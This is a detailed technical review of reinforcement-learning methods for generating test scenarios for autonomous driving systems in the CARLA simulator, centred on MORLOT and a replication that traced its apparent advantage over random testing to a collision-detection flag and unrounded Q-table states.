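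The time-to-collision reward gave the best overall results. With it, DeepQTest produced more realistic collisions than DeepCollision, in less time, and its scenarios were more varied. Once trained, DeepQTest took an average of 10.57 seconds to cause a realistic collision, across four roads and 20 repetitions.

DeepCollision also controls the whole scene with a single agent, but real road users act independently. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* proposes a separate agent for each of the other road users.

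### What a single reward leaves out

Another experiment by Corso and colleagues shows how one kind of failure can dominate a search's results. Two cars approached a crossing with a pedestrian on each side, and coming too close to a pedestrian or to the other car counted as a failure. They used tree search to compare the original reward with one that gave a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. Each search returned 25 failures.

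| Type of failure | Original reward | With a bonus for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Cars get too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

The original reward led to the same kind of failure 25 times, with a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped. The bonus uncovered two other kinds, but pedestrians still caused most of the failures. Because the bonus measures differences in movement, it would reward a second pedestrian collision along a new path even if no test had yet made the car run a red light.

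In AST, a failure ends the run, and later runs concentrate on finding a more probable path to failure. DeepCollision can continue after a collision, because its episodes end only when the car reaches its destination or cannot move for a set time. But its reward measures only the danger of a collision. If thick fog makes the car stop and miss its deadline, the car violates a requirement. Because a stationary car may also be less likely to crash, the agent could learn to avoid the fog that exposed this violation.

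Ul Haq and colleagues noted in their MORLOT study that no earlier reinforcement learning tester for these systems had targeted many independent requirements at once. Training a separate agent for each requirement would again waste testing budget by splitting it evenly. A single agent could target them all if their rewards were added together, as in later work based on DeepCollision. But if a collision earns the same reward the tenth time as the first, an agent that has learned to cause one has little incentive to try anything else. A DQN trained on a combined reward also can't drop a covered requirement the way MOSA can, because it has only one value for each action, with no separate part for each requirement.

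## Reinforcement learning with one table per requirement: MORLOT

MORLOT (Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing) keeps a separate Q-table for each requirement instead of using a combined reward. Ul Haq and colleagues presented it at ICSE in 2023, a year after SAMOTA. It has an archive and a list of uncovered objectives, as MOSA and FITEST do, and it changes the scene while the car drives, as DeepCollision does.

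### The algorithm

MORLOT starts with an empty archive, a list of all the objectives and one table per objective. The tables can be blank or left over from earlier testing. It then runs one simulation after another until the budget runs out, each from the same initial scene. At every time step it goes through this cycle:

1. It observes the state.
2. With probability $\epsilon$, it picks a random action. Otherwise, it finds the uncovered objective that had the highest reward at the previous step, and takes the action that this objective's table rates best for the current state.
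3. It applies the change and calculates a reward for every requirement.
4. It updates all the tables, including those of covered objectives.
5. It adds the state and the action to its record of the current scenario.
6. It checks every requirement. If the system has violated one, MORLOT strikes that objective off the list and archives the scenario, unless the archive already holds a shorter one for it.

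MORLOT checks every requirement in step 6, so one simulation can cover several objectives. MORLOT can also replace an archived scenario with a shorter one long after covering the objective.

The record includes states because a list of changes alone explains little. For example, an engineer who reads that the fog thickened slightly also needs to know how far apart the cars were at that moment.

MORLOT keeps updating the tables of covered objectives so that testers can reuse them on the next version of the driving system. Ul Haq and colleagues left testing this idea to future work. Old tables, like an old SAMOTA database, may be out of date.

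### What MORLOT observes and changes

For the experiment, the state consisted of 19 numbers, which Ul Haq (2022), in *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, lists as follows:

- six for the ego vehicle (position, speed and acceleration, each along two axes)
- six for the vehicle in front, measured relative to the ego vehicle
- four for one pedestrian (direction and speed, each along two axes)
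- three for weather, fog and light

To keep the tables manageable, the design places the two vehicles on a coarse grid and rounds speeds and accelerations to one decimal place. Weather, fog and light change in steps of 2.5. Weather and fog still have 41 possible values each and light has 61, which gives 102,541 combinations before counting any vehicle or pedestrian. By comparison, a four-hour run of 48 simulations has at most 120,000 steps.

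Unlike DeepCollision's state, which included the traffic signal but no other road users, MORLOT's state includes the other road users but not the colour of the traffic light. The same 19 numbers can therefore describe a car approaching a red light or a green one. The state also leaves out the distance to signs and other static objects. Giamattei and colleagues describe the pedestrian's four numbers as position and speed, but the thesis describes them as direction and speed. If the thesis is right, the state does not include the distance to the pedestrian.

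At each step MORLOT makes one of 17 small changes.

| What changes | Size of one change | Range | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle of the vehicle in front | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Steering of the vehicle in front | 0.01 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| Position of the light source | 2.5° | −30° (night) to 120° (evening) | 2 |
| Weather | 2.5 | 0 (clear) to 100 (thunderstorm) | 2 |
| Fog | 2.5 | 0 to 100 | 2 |
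| Pedestrian's speed | 0.05 m/s | 0.3 to 1.5 m/s | 2 |
| Pedestrian's direction, on either of two axes | 0.1 | −1 to 1 | 4 |
| Nothing | | | 1 |

MORLOT needs many steps to create a dangerous manoeuvre. For example, it needs ten actions to cut the throttle of the vehicle in front from full to zero, and cannot steer that vehicle during any of them.

### The rewards

For five of the six requirements, the reward depends on $d$, the distance that remains before a violation:

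$$w = \begin{cases} 1/d & \text{if } d > 0 \\ 1{,}000{,}000 & \text{if } d \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For the three collision requirements, $d$ is the gap between the ego vehicle and the other vehicle, the pedestrian or the static object. The published description also uses the plain distance for the lane and destination requirements, which would reward the tester when the car keeps to the centre of its lane or arrives. Giamattei and colleagues give a version that avoids this by scaling the distance from the lane's centre, or from the destination, to between 0 and 1 and subtracting it from 1. A car at 0.2 on the lane scale then gives the tester a reward of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a car at 0.9 gives it 10.

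The reward for the traffic-light requirement is 0 until the car runs a red light. It then becomes 1 according to Ul Haq and colleagues, or 1,000,000 according to Giamattei and colleagues.

### Choosing which requirement to pursue

Giamattei and colleagues illustrate the selection rule with two uncovered objectives, hitting the vehicle in front and hitting the pedestrian. The vehicle is 10 metres away and the pedestrian 20 metres away, as they are at the start of every run in the experiment. The rewards are 1/10 = 0.1 for the vehicle and 1/20 = 0.05 for the pedestrian, so MORLOT takes its next action from the vehicle table. That action might be to ease off the throttle of the vehicle in front, even if the best action in the pedestrian table is to turn the pedestrian towards the road.

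Suppose the vehicle in front later pulls ahead to 25 metres while the car comes within 15 metres of the pedestrian. The rewards become 0.04 and 0.067, so MORLOT switches to the pedestrian table. If it has already covered the vehicle objective, it uses the pedestrian table no matter how close the two vehicles are.

Distances in metres would not be comparable across all six requirements. The lane reward never falls below 1, so it would exceed the reward for any vehicle more than a metre away. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore scale every distance to between 0 and 1, so that each requirement contributes equally. But which objective counts as closest depends on the scale. If both gaps in the example are divided by 100 metres, the rewards are 10 for the vehicle and 5 for the pedestrian, so the vehicle still comes first. Dividing the pedestrian's gap by 400 metres instead would raise that reward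 to 20, and MORLOT would target the pedestrian even though the pedestrian is twice as far away as the vehicle.

The rule also keeps MORLOT from using the red-light table until it has covered all five other objectives, because the red-light reward is zero until a violation happens, while the distance-based rewards are always above zero. MORLOT never covered all five in the experiment, because no tester made the car hit a static object. Any red-light violations must therefore have come almost entirely from random actions or from actions chosen for another requirement. The possible exception is the first step of a run, when there are no rewards to compare and the published algorithm does not specify which table to use.

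A short distance also doesn't reliably indicate how easily a tester can cause a violation. A car may pass near a traffic sign on every run with no real chance of hitting it. Giamattei and colleagues later observed that the sign's objective could then determine the actions for the rest of the budget. MOSA and FITEST are partly protected against this because they keep the best scenario for each uncovered objective in every generation. MORLOT pursues one objective at a time, and its rule doesn't ensure that it will pursue the others.

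### Why each requirement has its own table

Suppose every table entry is zero and the car hits the vehicle in front while the pedestrian is 20 metres away. With the learning rate of 0.01, the entry for that state and action rises to 10,000 in the vehicle table but only to 0.0005 in the pedestrian table (using metres, as before). MORLOT can now drop the vehicle objective and stop using its table. If the rewards had gone into a single table, the 10,000 would have stayed there and steered later runs towards the same crash.

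The six tables can learn from the same simulation because Q-learning updates each table's entry using the best next action according to that table, whatever action the tester actually takes next. The pedestrian table can therefore still learn from a change made for the vehicle objective. Updating six tables instead of one also adds very little time compared with a five-minute simulation.

However, this experience is not equally useful to every table. While MORLOT targets the vehicle requirement, the pedestrian table gathers data mostly on situations where the pedestrian is far away. Giamattei and colleagues argue that separate tables turn a problem with many objectives into one with many agents, all trying to control the same scene. In their view, such a design needs methods for training the agents evenly, choosing between them, and encouraging what they call "altruism", where agents take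 account of each other's goals. MORLOT's only such method is its rule about the highest reward.

Ul Haq and colleagues chose tables over neural networks because tables are simple and tend to reach good values quickly. They planned to try deep Q-learning later.

### The experiment with TransFuser

Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, an end-to-end driving system that combines images from a front camera with readings from a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A network predicts the points the car should pass through next, and the system turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. When the study began, TransFuser ranked highest among the publicly available systems on CARLA's leaderboard for cars with sensors. They tested no other systems, partly because most drove so badly that even random testing would have found many violations. The version of TransFuser they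 used dates from 2021 and is weak by today's standards.

The evaluation used a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, all in Town05, the only standard CARLA map that TransFuser's developers had not used for training. Each run began in sunny weather on a dry road, with the pedestrian on a footpath.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with MOSA, FITEST and random testing with an archive. All four methods could make the same changes to the scene. MOSA and FITEST used MORLOT's rewards as their fitness scores and had populations of six. Their lists of changes had to be long enough for the slowest possible drive, and the simulator ignored any changes left over when the drive ended. The researchers ran each method ten times on each road, for four hours per run. They chose four hours because fitness had stopped improving by then in preliminary trials.

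MORLOT achieved significantly higher test suite effectiveness than every other tester on every road. The table gives effect sizes in favour of the tester named first, with p-values in brackets.

| Comparison | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT against random testing | 0.91 (0.001) | 0.99 (below 0.001) | 0.94 (0.001) |
| MORLOT against MOSA | 0.93 (0.001) | 1.00 (below 0.001) | 0.99 (below 0.001) |
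| MORLOT against FITEST | 0.88 (0.003) | 1.00 (below 0.001) | 0.95 (0.001) |
| MOSA against random testing | 0.35 (0.261) | 0.38 (0.120) | 0.19 (0.009) |
| FITEST against random testing | 0.43 (0.605) | 0.42 (0.261) | 0.37 (0.269) |

On the left turn, every MORLOT run beat every run of MOSA and FITEST.

### Which requirements the testers violated

The next table shows in how many of its ten runs each tester found at least one violation of each requirement.

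| Road | Tester | Lane | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Static object | Destination | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Random | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| | MOSA | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| | FITEST | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| | MORLOT | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Left turn | Random | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| | MOSA | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | FITEST | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
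| | MORLOT | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right turn | Random | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | MOSA | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | FITEST | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | MORLOT | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The rows add up to an average of 3.1 violated requirements per run for MORLOT on the straight road, 2.9 on the left turn and 2.4 on the right turn. Random testing averaged 1.6, 1.7 and 0.9. The totals over all 30 runs are 84 violated requirements for MORLOT and 42 for random testing.

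Two requirements account for 30 of MORLOT's 42 extra violations. Only MORLOT recorded any collisions with the vehicle in front (22 runs) or any red-light violations (eight runs). The totals for the other four requirements are much closer, at 54 and 42.

Random testing's zeros in the vehicle column are surprising. At five minutes per simulation, its 30 runs were roughly 1,440 drives behind a vehicle whose throttle and steering kept changing at random, yet none recorded a collision with it. The size of MORLOT's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether the experiment detected such collisions equally well for both methods.

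Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the zeros for static objects mainly to the objects' distance from the road.

Random testing made the car miss its destination in more runs than MORLOT did on the straight road (eight against five) and on the left turn (six against one). This could be luck, since even the larger difference has a p-value of about 0.06 under Fisher's exact test. Another possible reason is that MORLOT was searching for ways to cause collisions, while a car stuck behind a stopped vehicle can run out of time without hitting anything. MORLOT did better on the right turn, with six runs against three.

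MORLOT also missed violations in some runs that it found in others. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that more random exploration might help but could upset the balance between exploring and exploiting the values learned in the tables. They recommend running MORLOT several times if the budget allows.

### Explaining the gap

Ul Haq and colleagues attribute MORLOT's advantage mainly to its ability to respond to the state and rewards after each change during a run, which MOSA and FITEST cannot do. They found that the movement of the vehicle in front strongly affected both collisions with it and red-light violations. In one scenario, the vehicle in front stopped abruptly and then slowly drifted out of the camera's view, and the ego vehicle ran into it. This requires a long series of well-matched throttle and steering changes, which is unlikely to arise by chance.

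This explanation fits MOSA and FITEST better than random testing, because of when MORLOT's lead appeared. Ul Haq and colleagues measured effectiveness every 20 minutes, and MORLOT had the highest average at every measurement on all three roads. They tentatively credit the growing lead to continued learning and to the falling share of random actions. In the first 48 minutes, that share at minute $t$ was

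$$\epsilon(t) = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{t}{48},$$

which gives 0.63 after 20 minutes and an average of 0.81 up to that point. By the first measurement, MORLOT had completed about four simulations and picked roughly four out of five actions at random. It had had little chance to learn anything that would set it apart from random testing, yet it was already ahead.

The experiment also makes it hard to tell which part of MORLOT helped, because Ul Haq and colleagues did not test a version with a single table and a combined reward, or one that chose among the six tables at random. These comparisons would have shown whether separate tables and the selection rule improve on ordinary Q-learning.

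The MORLOT paper acknowledges that rounding the state differently could change the results. It argues that, since only MORLOT uses the state, poor rounding could only have worsened MORLOT's results and would not undermine the conclusion that it beat the other methods.

### The rivals left out

Ul Haq and colleagues left out SAMOTA and general multi-objective reinforcement learning. They also left out testers that target only one kind of failure, such as DeepCollision and adaptive stress testing, because they reasoned that repeating such a tester for each requirement would leave too little of the budget for each.

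It is therefore reasonable to expect these testers to do worse, but this still needs to be measured. A single-objective learner trained only on the requirement about the vehicle in front would have been especially informative, because that requirement accounts for over half of MORLOT's lead over random testing. It would also have shown how much MORLOT loses by pursuing several requirements at once.

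### How realistic the scenarios are

Ul Haq and colleagues kept each change small so that the scenes would stay physically possible, and defended unlikely scenes with the example of an incapacitated driver. But small changes can add up to large ones over a run. Forty fog actions in a row take the scene from clear air to the thickest fog, and 60 light actions take it from night through daytime to evening. The longest runs last 2,500 steps, so either change can happen within 3% of such a run. An incapacitated driver would explain the movements of the vehicle in front, but not such fast changes in fog and light. A tester who wants believable weather would need to limit how much it can change over a whole run, as well as at each step.

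Giamattei and colleagues later re-ran the comparison between MORLOT and random testing on the same three roads. When they used the simulator's sensors to detect collisions for both testers, they found no significant difference.

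## The replication in which MORLOT did no better than random testing

Giamattei and colleagues, including MOSA co-creator Paolo Tonella, ran the code that Ul Haq and colleagues had released. They used the same version of TransFuser, the same three roads and the same four-hour budget. Before starting, they checked that TransFuser broke no requirement when it drove each route undisturbed.

The replication doubled the number of repetitions to 20. MORLOT ran in one configuration and random testing in two, which differed only in how the software detected violations. Testing all three configurations on three roads took 180 runs and 720 hours of computing.

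### Two ways to detect a collision

The released code has a configuration flag named "RL", which should be true for MORLOT and false for random testing. The flag is true by default, and the instructions did not mention it at first.

The flag matters because the code gets information about violations from two sources. The simulator's sensors report collisions and lane departures, and the code stores these reports in a file. The code also calculates the distances between objects and checks whether they have passed a threshold, which is zero for collisions.

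When the flag is true, MORLOT reads the file at every time step and then deletes it. Random testing reads the file only at the end of a drive, so it gets at most the sensor reports from the last step and depends on the calculated distances for the rest of the drive. When the flag is false, random testing can use the sensor reports from the whole drive.

The distances are calculated between the centres of two objects, whereas a sensor reports a collision as soon as the boxes around the objects overlap. The table shows how far apart the centres of two cars are when they first touch, if each car is 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide.

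| Type of contact | Distance between centres | Sensor | Distance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car hits the other squarely from behind | 4.5 m | Collision | No collision |
| The same, but 1 metre off to one side | 4.6 m | Collision | No collision |
| The cars scrape side against side | 2.0 m | Collision | No collision |

The distance could reach zero only if the two cars occupied the same space. MORLOT avoids this problem because its code sets the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor reports a violation. If MORLOT and random testing caused the same rear-end crash, MORLOT would cover the objective and receive a reward of 1,000,000, while random testing with the wrong setting would record a safe drive.

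In their March 2024 preprint, Giamattei and colleagues noted only that the logged distance at most collisions was close to the threshold without passing it. In the version a journal accepted that October, they explained that the distance was measured between the centres of the objects. The small logged values make sense if the code divides distances in metres by 100, because 4.5 metres then becomes 0.045.

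Measuring distance between objects' centres cannot explain the missed red-light violations, since running a red light involves no distance between objects. Those violations were probably missed because random testing checked the file for reports only at the end of the drive. This may also explain why random testing still recorded some pedestrian collisions with the wrong setting, because a report from the last step would still have been in the file.

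### Results with each setting

The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour run. "Sensors" means random testing with the flag set to false, and "distances" means random testing with the default setting.

| Road | Tester | Lane | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Static object | Destination | Red light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | MORLOT | 0.15 | 1.40 | 3.80 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 6.15 |
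| | Random, sensors | 0.20 | 1.50 | 3.85 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 6.20 |
| | Random, distances | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | MORLOT | 5.85 | 9.60 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 16.35 |
| | Random, sensors | 4.90 | 9.20 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.35 |
| | Random, distances | 4.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | MORLOT | 0 | 0.60 | 3.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 5.45 |
| | Random, sensors | 0 | 0.45 | 3.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 5.30 |
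| | Random, distances | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.10 |

MORLOT found an average total of 27.95 violations across the three roads, 4% more than the 26.85 found by random testing with sensors. With the default setting, random testing averaged only 8.30. Fewer collisions with the vehicle in front accounted for 60% of the drop from 26.85, and fewer pedestrian collisions for most of the rest. The numbers of lane and destination violations hardly changed.

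The original study counted the runs with at least one violation, so its figures are not directly comparable with these averages, except where they are zero. Ul Haq and colleagues recorded no collision with the vehicle in front in any of their 30 random runs. At the rates the sensors measured in the replication, those runs would have contained about 112 such collisions, 92 of them on the left turn. With the default setting, the replication also recorded no such collisions on any of the three roads.

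The red-light results changed in the same way. On the right turn, random testing with sensors caused almost as many red-light violations as MORLOT did. This undermines the original conclusion that only MORLOT could control the vehicle in front well enough to cause them.

Giamattei and colleagues also compared coverage, their name for test suite effectiveness. MORLOT and random testing with sensors each covered between two and four requirements, while random testing with distances never covered more than two. On the straight road and the left turn, MORLOT's median coverage was slightly lower than that of random testing with sensors, but on the right turn it was higher. The Friedman test showed at least one difference among the three configurations on every road, and Dunn's test gave these p-values for each pair.

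| Comparison of coverage | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT against random, sensors | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| MORLOT against random, distances | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Random, sensors against random, distances | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The last row compares random testing under two settings. The change of setting alone produced a difference as significant as the one between MORLOT and the supposedly weaker method it was compared with.

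MORLOT was also no faster than random testing with sensors. Giamattei and colleagues plotted average coverage every 20 minutes and measured the area under each curve, which is larger when a tester covers requirements earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, MORLOT scored 0.52 on the straight road, 0.64 on the left turn and 0.60 on the right turn. Random testing with sensors scored 0.57, 0.67 and 0.56, and the p-value for the comparison was 1.00 on every road. Random testing with distances scored only 0.23, 0.30 and 0.19.

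This helps to explain why MORLOT was ahead in the original experiment before it had time to learn much. If the software recorded MORLOT's collisions but missed those of random testing, MORLOT would have led from the first crash.

A high p-value does not prove that two testers are equally good, and 20 runs could miss a small difference. More convincing evidence is that MORLOT and random testing with sensors caused similar numbers of violations of almost every requirement on every road. The largest gap was less than one violation per run (5.85 against 4.90 lane violations on the left turn).

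In the original study, Ul Haq and colleagues found that random testing made the car miss its destination in six of ten runs on the left turn. In the replication, no tester made it do so on that turn. The cause is unclear, but the difference does not affect the comparison between MORLOT and random testing, since both scored zero.

### MOSA and FITEST

Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun MOSA or FITEST, so the replication provides no corrected results for either. The same flaw may explain why neither algorithm recorded a collision with the vehicle in front or a red-light violation in the original experiment. Giamattei and colleagues report that the code for all testers that do not use reinforcement learning reads the sensor file only at the end of a drive. That should include MOSA and FITEST, but this is an inference, because the published results do not show which setting the original team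 used for them.

If MOSA and FITEST did run with the wrong setting, it probably affected their searches as well as their scores. Random testing ignores its results when it picks the next change, so a missed collision only lowers its count, but an evolutionary search uses its results to select parents. If MOSA had made the car hit the vehicle in front without registering the crash, it would have kept that objective and run more simulations to find a collision it had already caused. The crash could also have received a lower fitness than it deserved, making that scenario less likely to survive.

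The original finding that MORLOT beat MOSA and FITEST by a large margin is therefore unreliable, although MORLOT might still be better than either. Twenty runs each of MOSA and FITEST on the three roads would take another 480 hours. The finding that these two did no better than random testing is also uncertain, because all three may have missed collisions, and not necessarily to the same extent.

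### The response

Ul Haq and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They added the flag to the instructions for their code, which will help anyone who reruns the experiment but does not show how they had set it for the published comparison. The best evidence that they used the default is that random testing, run with that setting, again scored zero for collisions with the vehicle in front.

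ICSE, the conference where MORLOT first appeared, scheduled a talk by Giamattei and colleagues for May 2025. Song and colleagues published a review with practitioners 19 months after the journal accepted the replication, and still described MORLOT as a way to find failures efficiently. The practitioners asked for a common framework for comparing testing methods.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made such a comparison in a related field. They tested five fuzzers, programs that generate many varied inputs to find failures, on systems trained by reinforcement learning. They found that random testing outperformed many of the proposed methods, particularly on simple tasks, yet researchers often leave it out of their comparisons. Guided methods became more useful in complex environments such as CARLA.

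Kang and colleagues chose systems that seldom failed under random testing, because differences between testing methods can be hard to see on a system that fails easily. This may have happened on the left turn in the MORLOT experiments. Random testing ran about 48 drives per run, and the car hit the vehicle in front in roughly one in five of them, so a better method had little room to improve coverage of that requirement. On the right turn, however, such collisions were rare, and MORLOT still had no clear advantage.

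### A table that kept growing

Giamattei and colleagues next looked at why MORLOT, which was supposed to learn, did no better than random testing. The first reason was how the code stored states.

Giamattei and colleagues found that the released code joined the unrounded values of all 19 state variables into one string of text, although the original paper had described rounding them. The Q-table started empty and gained a row whenever a new string appeared. MORLOT therefore treated two states as unrelated if the car was travelling at 8.31 metres per second in one and 8.32 in the other, even if the other 18 values were identical.

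To see how often states recurred, they ran MORLOT three more times on each road and tracked the number of rows in its table. These runs were separate so that the extra logging could not slow down the main experiment. The number of rows rose almost linearly with the number of steps, since nearly every step added a new row. If the agent had been returning to familiar states, the growth would have slowed.

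A new row contains no experience, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action over another. MORLOT could reduce its share of deliberately random actions to 10%, as planned, but its other choices would still be close to guesses.

The lack of repeated states also prevented MORLOT from learning sequences of actions. Suppose it takes ten cuts to the throttle to stop the vehicle in front, and the ego vehicle crashes into it after the tenth. Q-learning first credits only the tenth cut. The agent must pass through the ninth state again before it can credit the ninth cut, and so on, so crediting the first cut would take ten passes through the same ten states. That is unlikely in a run of about 48 simulations even if the state values are sensibly rounded, and practically impossible if they are continuous.

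Rounding the values more coarsely would help, but 19 variables still make a very large table. Even if each variable had only two possible values, there would be

$$2^{19} = 524{,}288$$

states, over four times the 120,000 steps that a four-hour run allows at most. A drive would visit only a small part of these, because the weather and the positions of the cars change gradually, so some states would recur. But the state also records the ego vehicle's absolute position on the road. The same dangerous gap between two cars therefore counts as a new state further along the route, and the agent has to learn about it from scratch.

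Ul Haq and colleagues had reasoned that poor rounding could only worsen MORLOT's results, and the replication suggests that the state design did worsen them. Their reasoning did not cover an error in how the software scored the other testers, which could still distort the comparison.

### Stuck on the static object

The second reason was MORLOT's rule of pursuing the uncovered objective with the highest reward. Giamattei and colleagues recorded the rewards during the experiment.

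| Requirement | Mean reward | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit the vehicle in front | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Do not hit the pedestrian | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| Do not hit static objects | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Keep to the lane | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Reach the destination | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The red-light requirement is missing because its reward is all or nothing.

On the straight road, MORLOT usually first covered the vehicle and pedestrian requirements, which have the two highest mean rewards. Once these were covered, the static-object requirement had the highest mean reward of those left, four times that of the lane requirement, and MORLOT then began taking its actions from the static-object table. No tester ever made the car hit a static object, so that requirement stayed uncovered and MORLOT used up the rest of its budget on it.

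The reward formula shows how hard it was for the lane requirement to get a turn. On the lane scale, where 0 is the centre, the median reward of 1.1 puts the car at about 0.09. To exceed the static-object median of 5.3, the car would have to reach

$$1 - \frac{1}{5.3} \approx 0.81.$$

MORLOT would therefore target a lane violation only when the car had already drifted most of the way to one, unless the static objects were unusually far away. The rule gave the tester little chance to start the drift deliberately.

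The destination reward is highest at the start, when the ego vehicle has the whole route ahead of it, and falls as the vehicle makes progress, almost regardless of what the tester does. The exception is when the vehicle in front stops and the ego vehicle waits behind it, which keeps the reward constant. The reward therefore gives the tester little information about which actions would delay the ego vehicle. The recorded mean of 0.8 also does not fit the published formula, whose value cannot fall below 1, so the code apparently calculates this reward differently.

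On the left turn, MORLOT covered the lane and vehicle requirements first, which left the pedestrian and static-object requirements with the highest rewards. The pedestrian requirement had the higher mean reward, but the medians were only 0.6 apart and the pedestrian reward varied widely, so the static-object reward could easily be higher at many steps. Giamattei and colleagues observed MORLOT using the static-object table there as well.

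A different problem may have limited MORLOT on the right turn. It averaged 0.60 collisions with the vehicle in front per run, so at least eight of its 20 runs had none. In those runs, the vehicle requirement stayed on the list and had the highest typical reward, so MORLOT probably kept using that requirement's table until time ran out. This wasted less time than pursuing a collision with a static object, because hitting the vehicle was at least possible, but finding violations of the other requirements depended just as much on chance.

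A time limit for each objective would stop an impossible one from taking up the whole search. For example, MORLOT could set an objective aside after an hour without progress and return to it later. But if the objective was hard but achievable, a short limit might cut off the search just before it succeeded.

Fixing the selection rule alone would probably not have made MORLOT better than random testing. If the tables contain almost no useful experience, it makes little difference which one supplies the next action. This may also be why getting stuck did not make MORLOT worse than random testing, because the static-object table had not learned enough to steer the scene in any particular direction. When Giamattei and colleagues later applied Q-learning to a single requirement, with no need to choose between tables, it still did no better than random testing.

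## A deep reinforcement learner on one requirement at a time

The experiment that applied Q-learning to a single requirement also included a DQN, which can apply experience from one state to similar ones. Giamattei and colleagues kept TransFuser, the three roads, the 19 state variables, the 17 small scene changes and the original rewards. Because each run targeted only one requirement, the tester no longer chose between objectives and could not get stuck on static objects.

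They started with collisions with the vehicle in front, which the replication had shown were possible on every road. They cite studies attributing more than 80% of accidents involving automated cars in California to other vehicles' manoeuvres. A simulation ended when the ego vehicle hit the vehicle in front or overtook it, since overtaking made that collision impossible. They later added lane keeping and pedestrian collisions. Each tester had 20 four-hour runs per road for each requirement, and the experiments took 1,680 hours in all. Random testing used the simulator's sensors throughout, so the detection flaw in the original comparison did not recur.

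### Nine comparisons with random testing

Giamattei and colleagues ran Q-learning only on vehicle collisions. It did no better than random testing (p = 1.00 on all three roads) and, like random testing, picked the 17 actions about equally often.

The DQN learned to favour some actions over others, with mixed results. The table compares how many violations the DQN and random testing each found.

| Requirement | Road | Violations found | p-value | Result for the DQN |
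|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit the vehicle in front | Straight | About twice as many as random testing, which averaged one per run | 0.004 | Better |
| | Left turn | Fewer than random testing, which averaged 11 per run | 0.002 | Worse |
| | Right turn | About twice as many as random testing, which averaged less than one per run | 0.003 | Better |
| Keep to the lane | Straight | One violation in 3 of 20 runs, against 1 of 20 | 0.317 | Undecided |
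| | Left turn | About four per run for both | 0.686 | Undecided |
| | Right turn | A violation in 2 of 20 runs, against none | 0.157 | Undecided |
| Do not hit pedestrians | Straight | Fewer | 0.005 | Worse |
| | Left turn | More | 0.0505 | Undecided |
| | Right turn | Fewer | 0.022 | Worse |

The DQN was significantly better in two comparisons and significantly worse in three, with four undecided. Applying the Bonferroni correction to all nine lowers the significance threshold to 0.0056, which makes the right-turn pedestrian result undecided too. The left-turn pedestrian result might become significant in the DQN's favor with more data, but Giamattei and colleagues estimated that settling it would take about 140 runs, or 560 hours, for each tester.

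In their abstract, Giamattei and colleagues describe "an effective policy that outperforms random search" without mentioning the losses. Nearly the same sentence appeared in the abstract of their March 2024 preprint, for which they had tested only vehicle collisions and the DQN had won on two roads out of three. They kept the claim in the final version, although none of the six comparisons they added significantly favoured the DQN.

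Giamattei and colleagues argue that the DQN helps most where random testing struggles. The direction of the results fits this well. In the replication, random testing averaged 1.5 violations or fewer for five of the nine pairs of requirement and road. In the new experiment, the DQN found more violations than random testing for all five of these pairs, but only two of the differences were significant. For the other four pairs, it found about as many or fewer.

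The DQN was also sometimes faster than the other two testers. On the straight road, it caused its first vehicle collision an hour earlier on average and needed less than half the budget to match their totals. But for roughly the first 50 minutes, while it was still exploring, it did no better than random testing.

The comparison is less favourable to the DQN when a tester has several requirements, because the DQN needs a separate four-hour run for each. Random testing does not target any particular requirement, so one run can check for violations of all of them. Three DQN runs take 12 hours, and random testing should find about three times as many vehicle collisions in that time as it does in four hours. That would outweigh the DQN's twofold advantage on the straight road and the right turn. Giamattei and colleagues did not test a version of MORLOT with one DQN per requirement.

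### When getting closer does not cause a crash

To find out why the DQN failed on the left turn, Giamattei and colleagues plotted the path of the vehicle in front for every collision. On all three roads, TransFuser crashed because that vehicle had stopped partly in the ego vehicle's lane. Sometimes the tester had made it brake there, but more often it had hit an obstacle beside the road and stopped with its rear in the lane.

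On the straight road and the right turn, the obstacles stood on the right, and the DQN learned to steer the front vehicle into them. All the right-turn collisions happened on the long straight stretch before the turn, so the DQN's two wins came from much the same situation and exposed much the same weakness in TransFuser. Although the number of crashes doubled, the number of faults for an engineer to repair did not.

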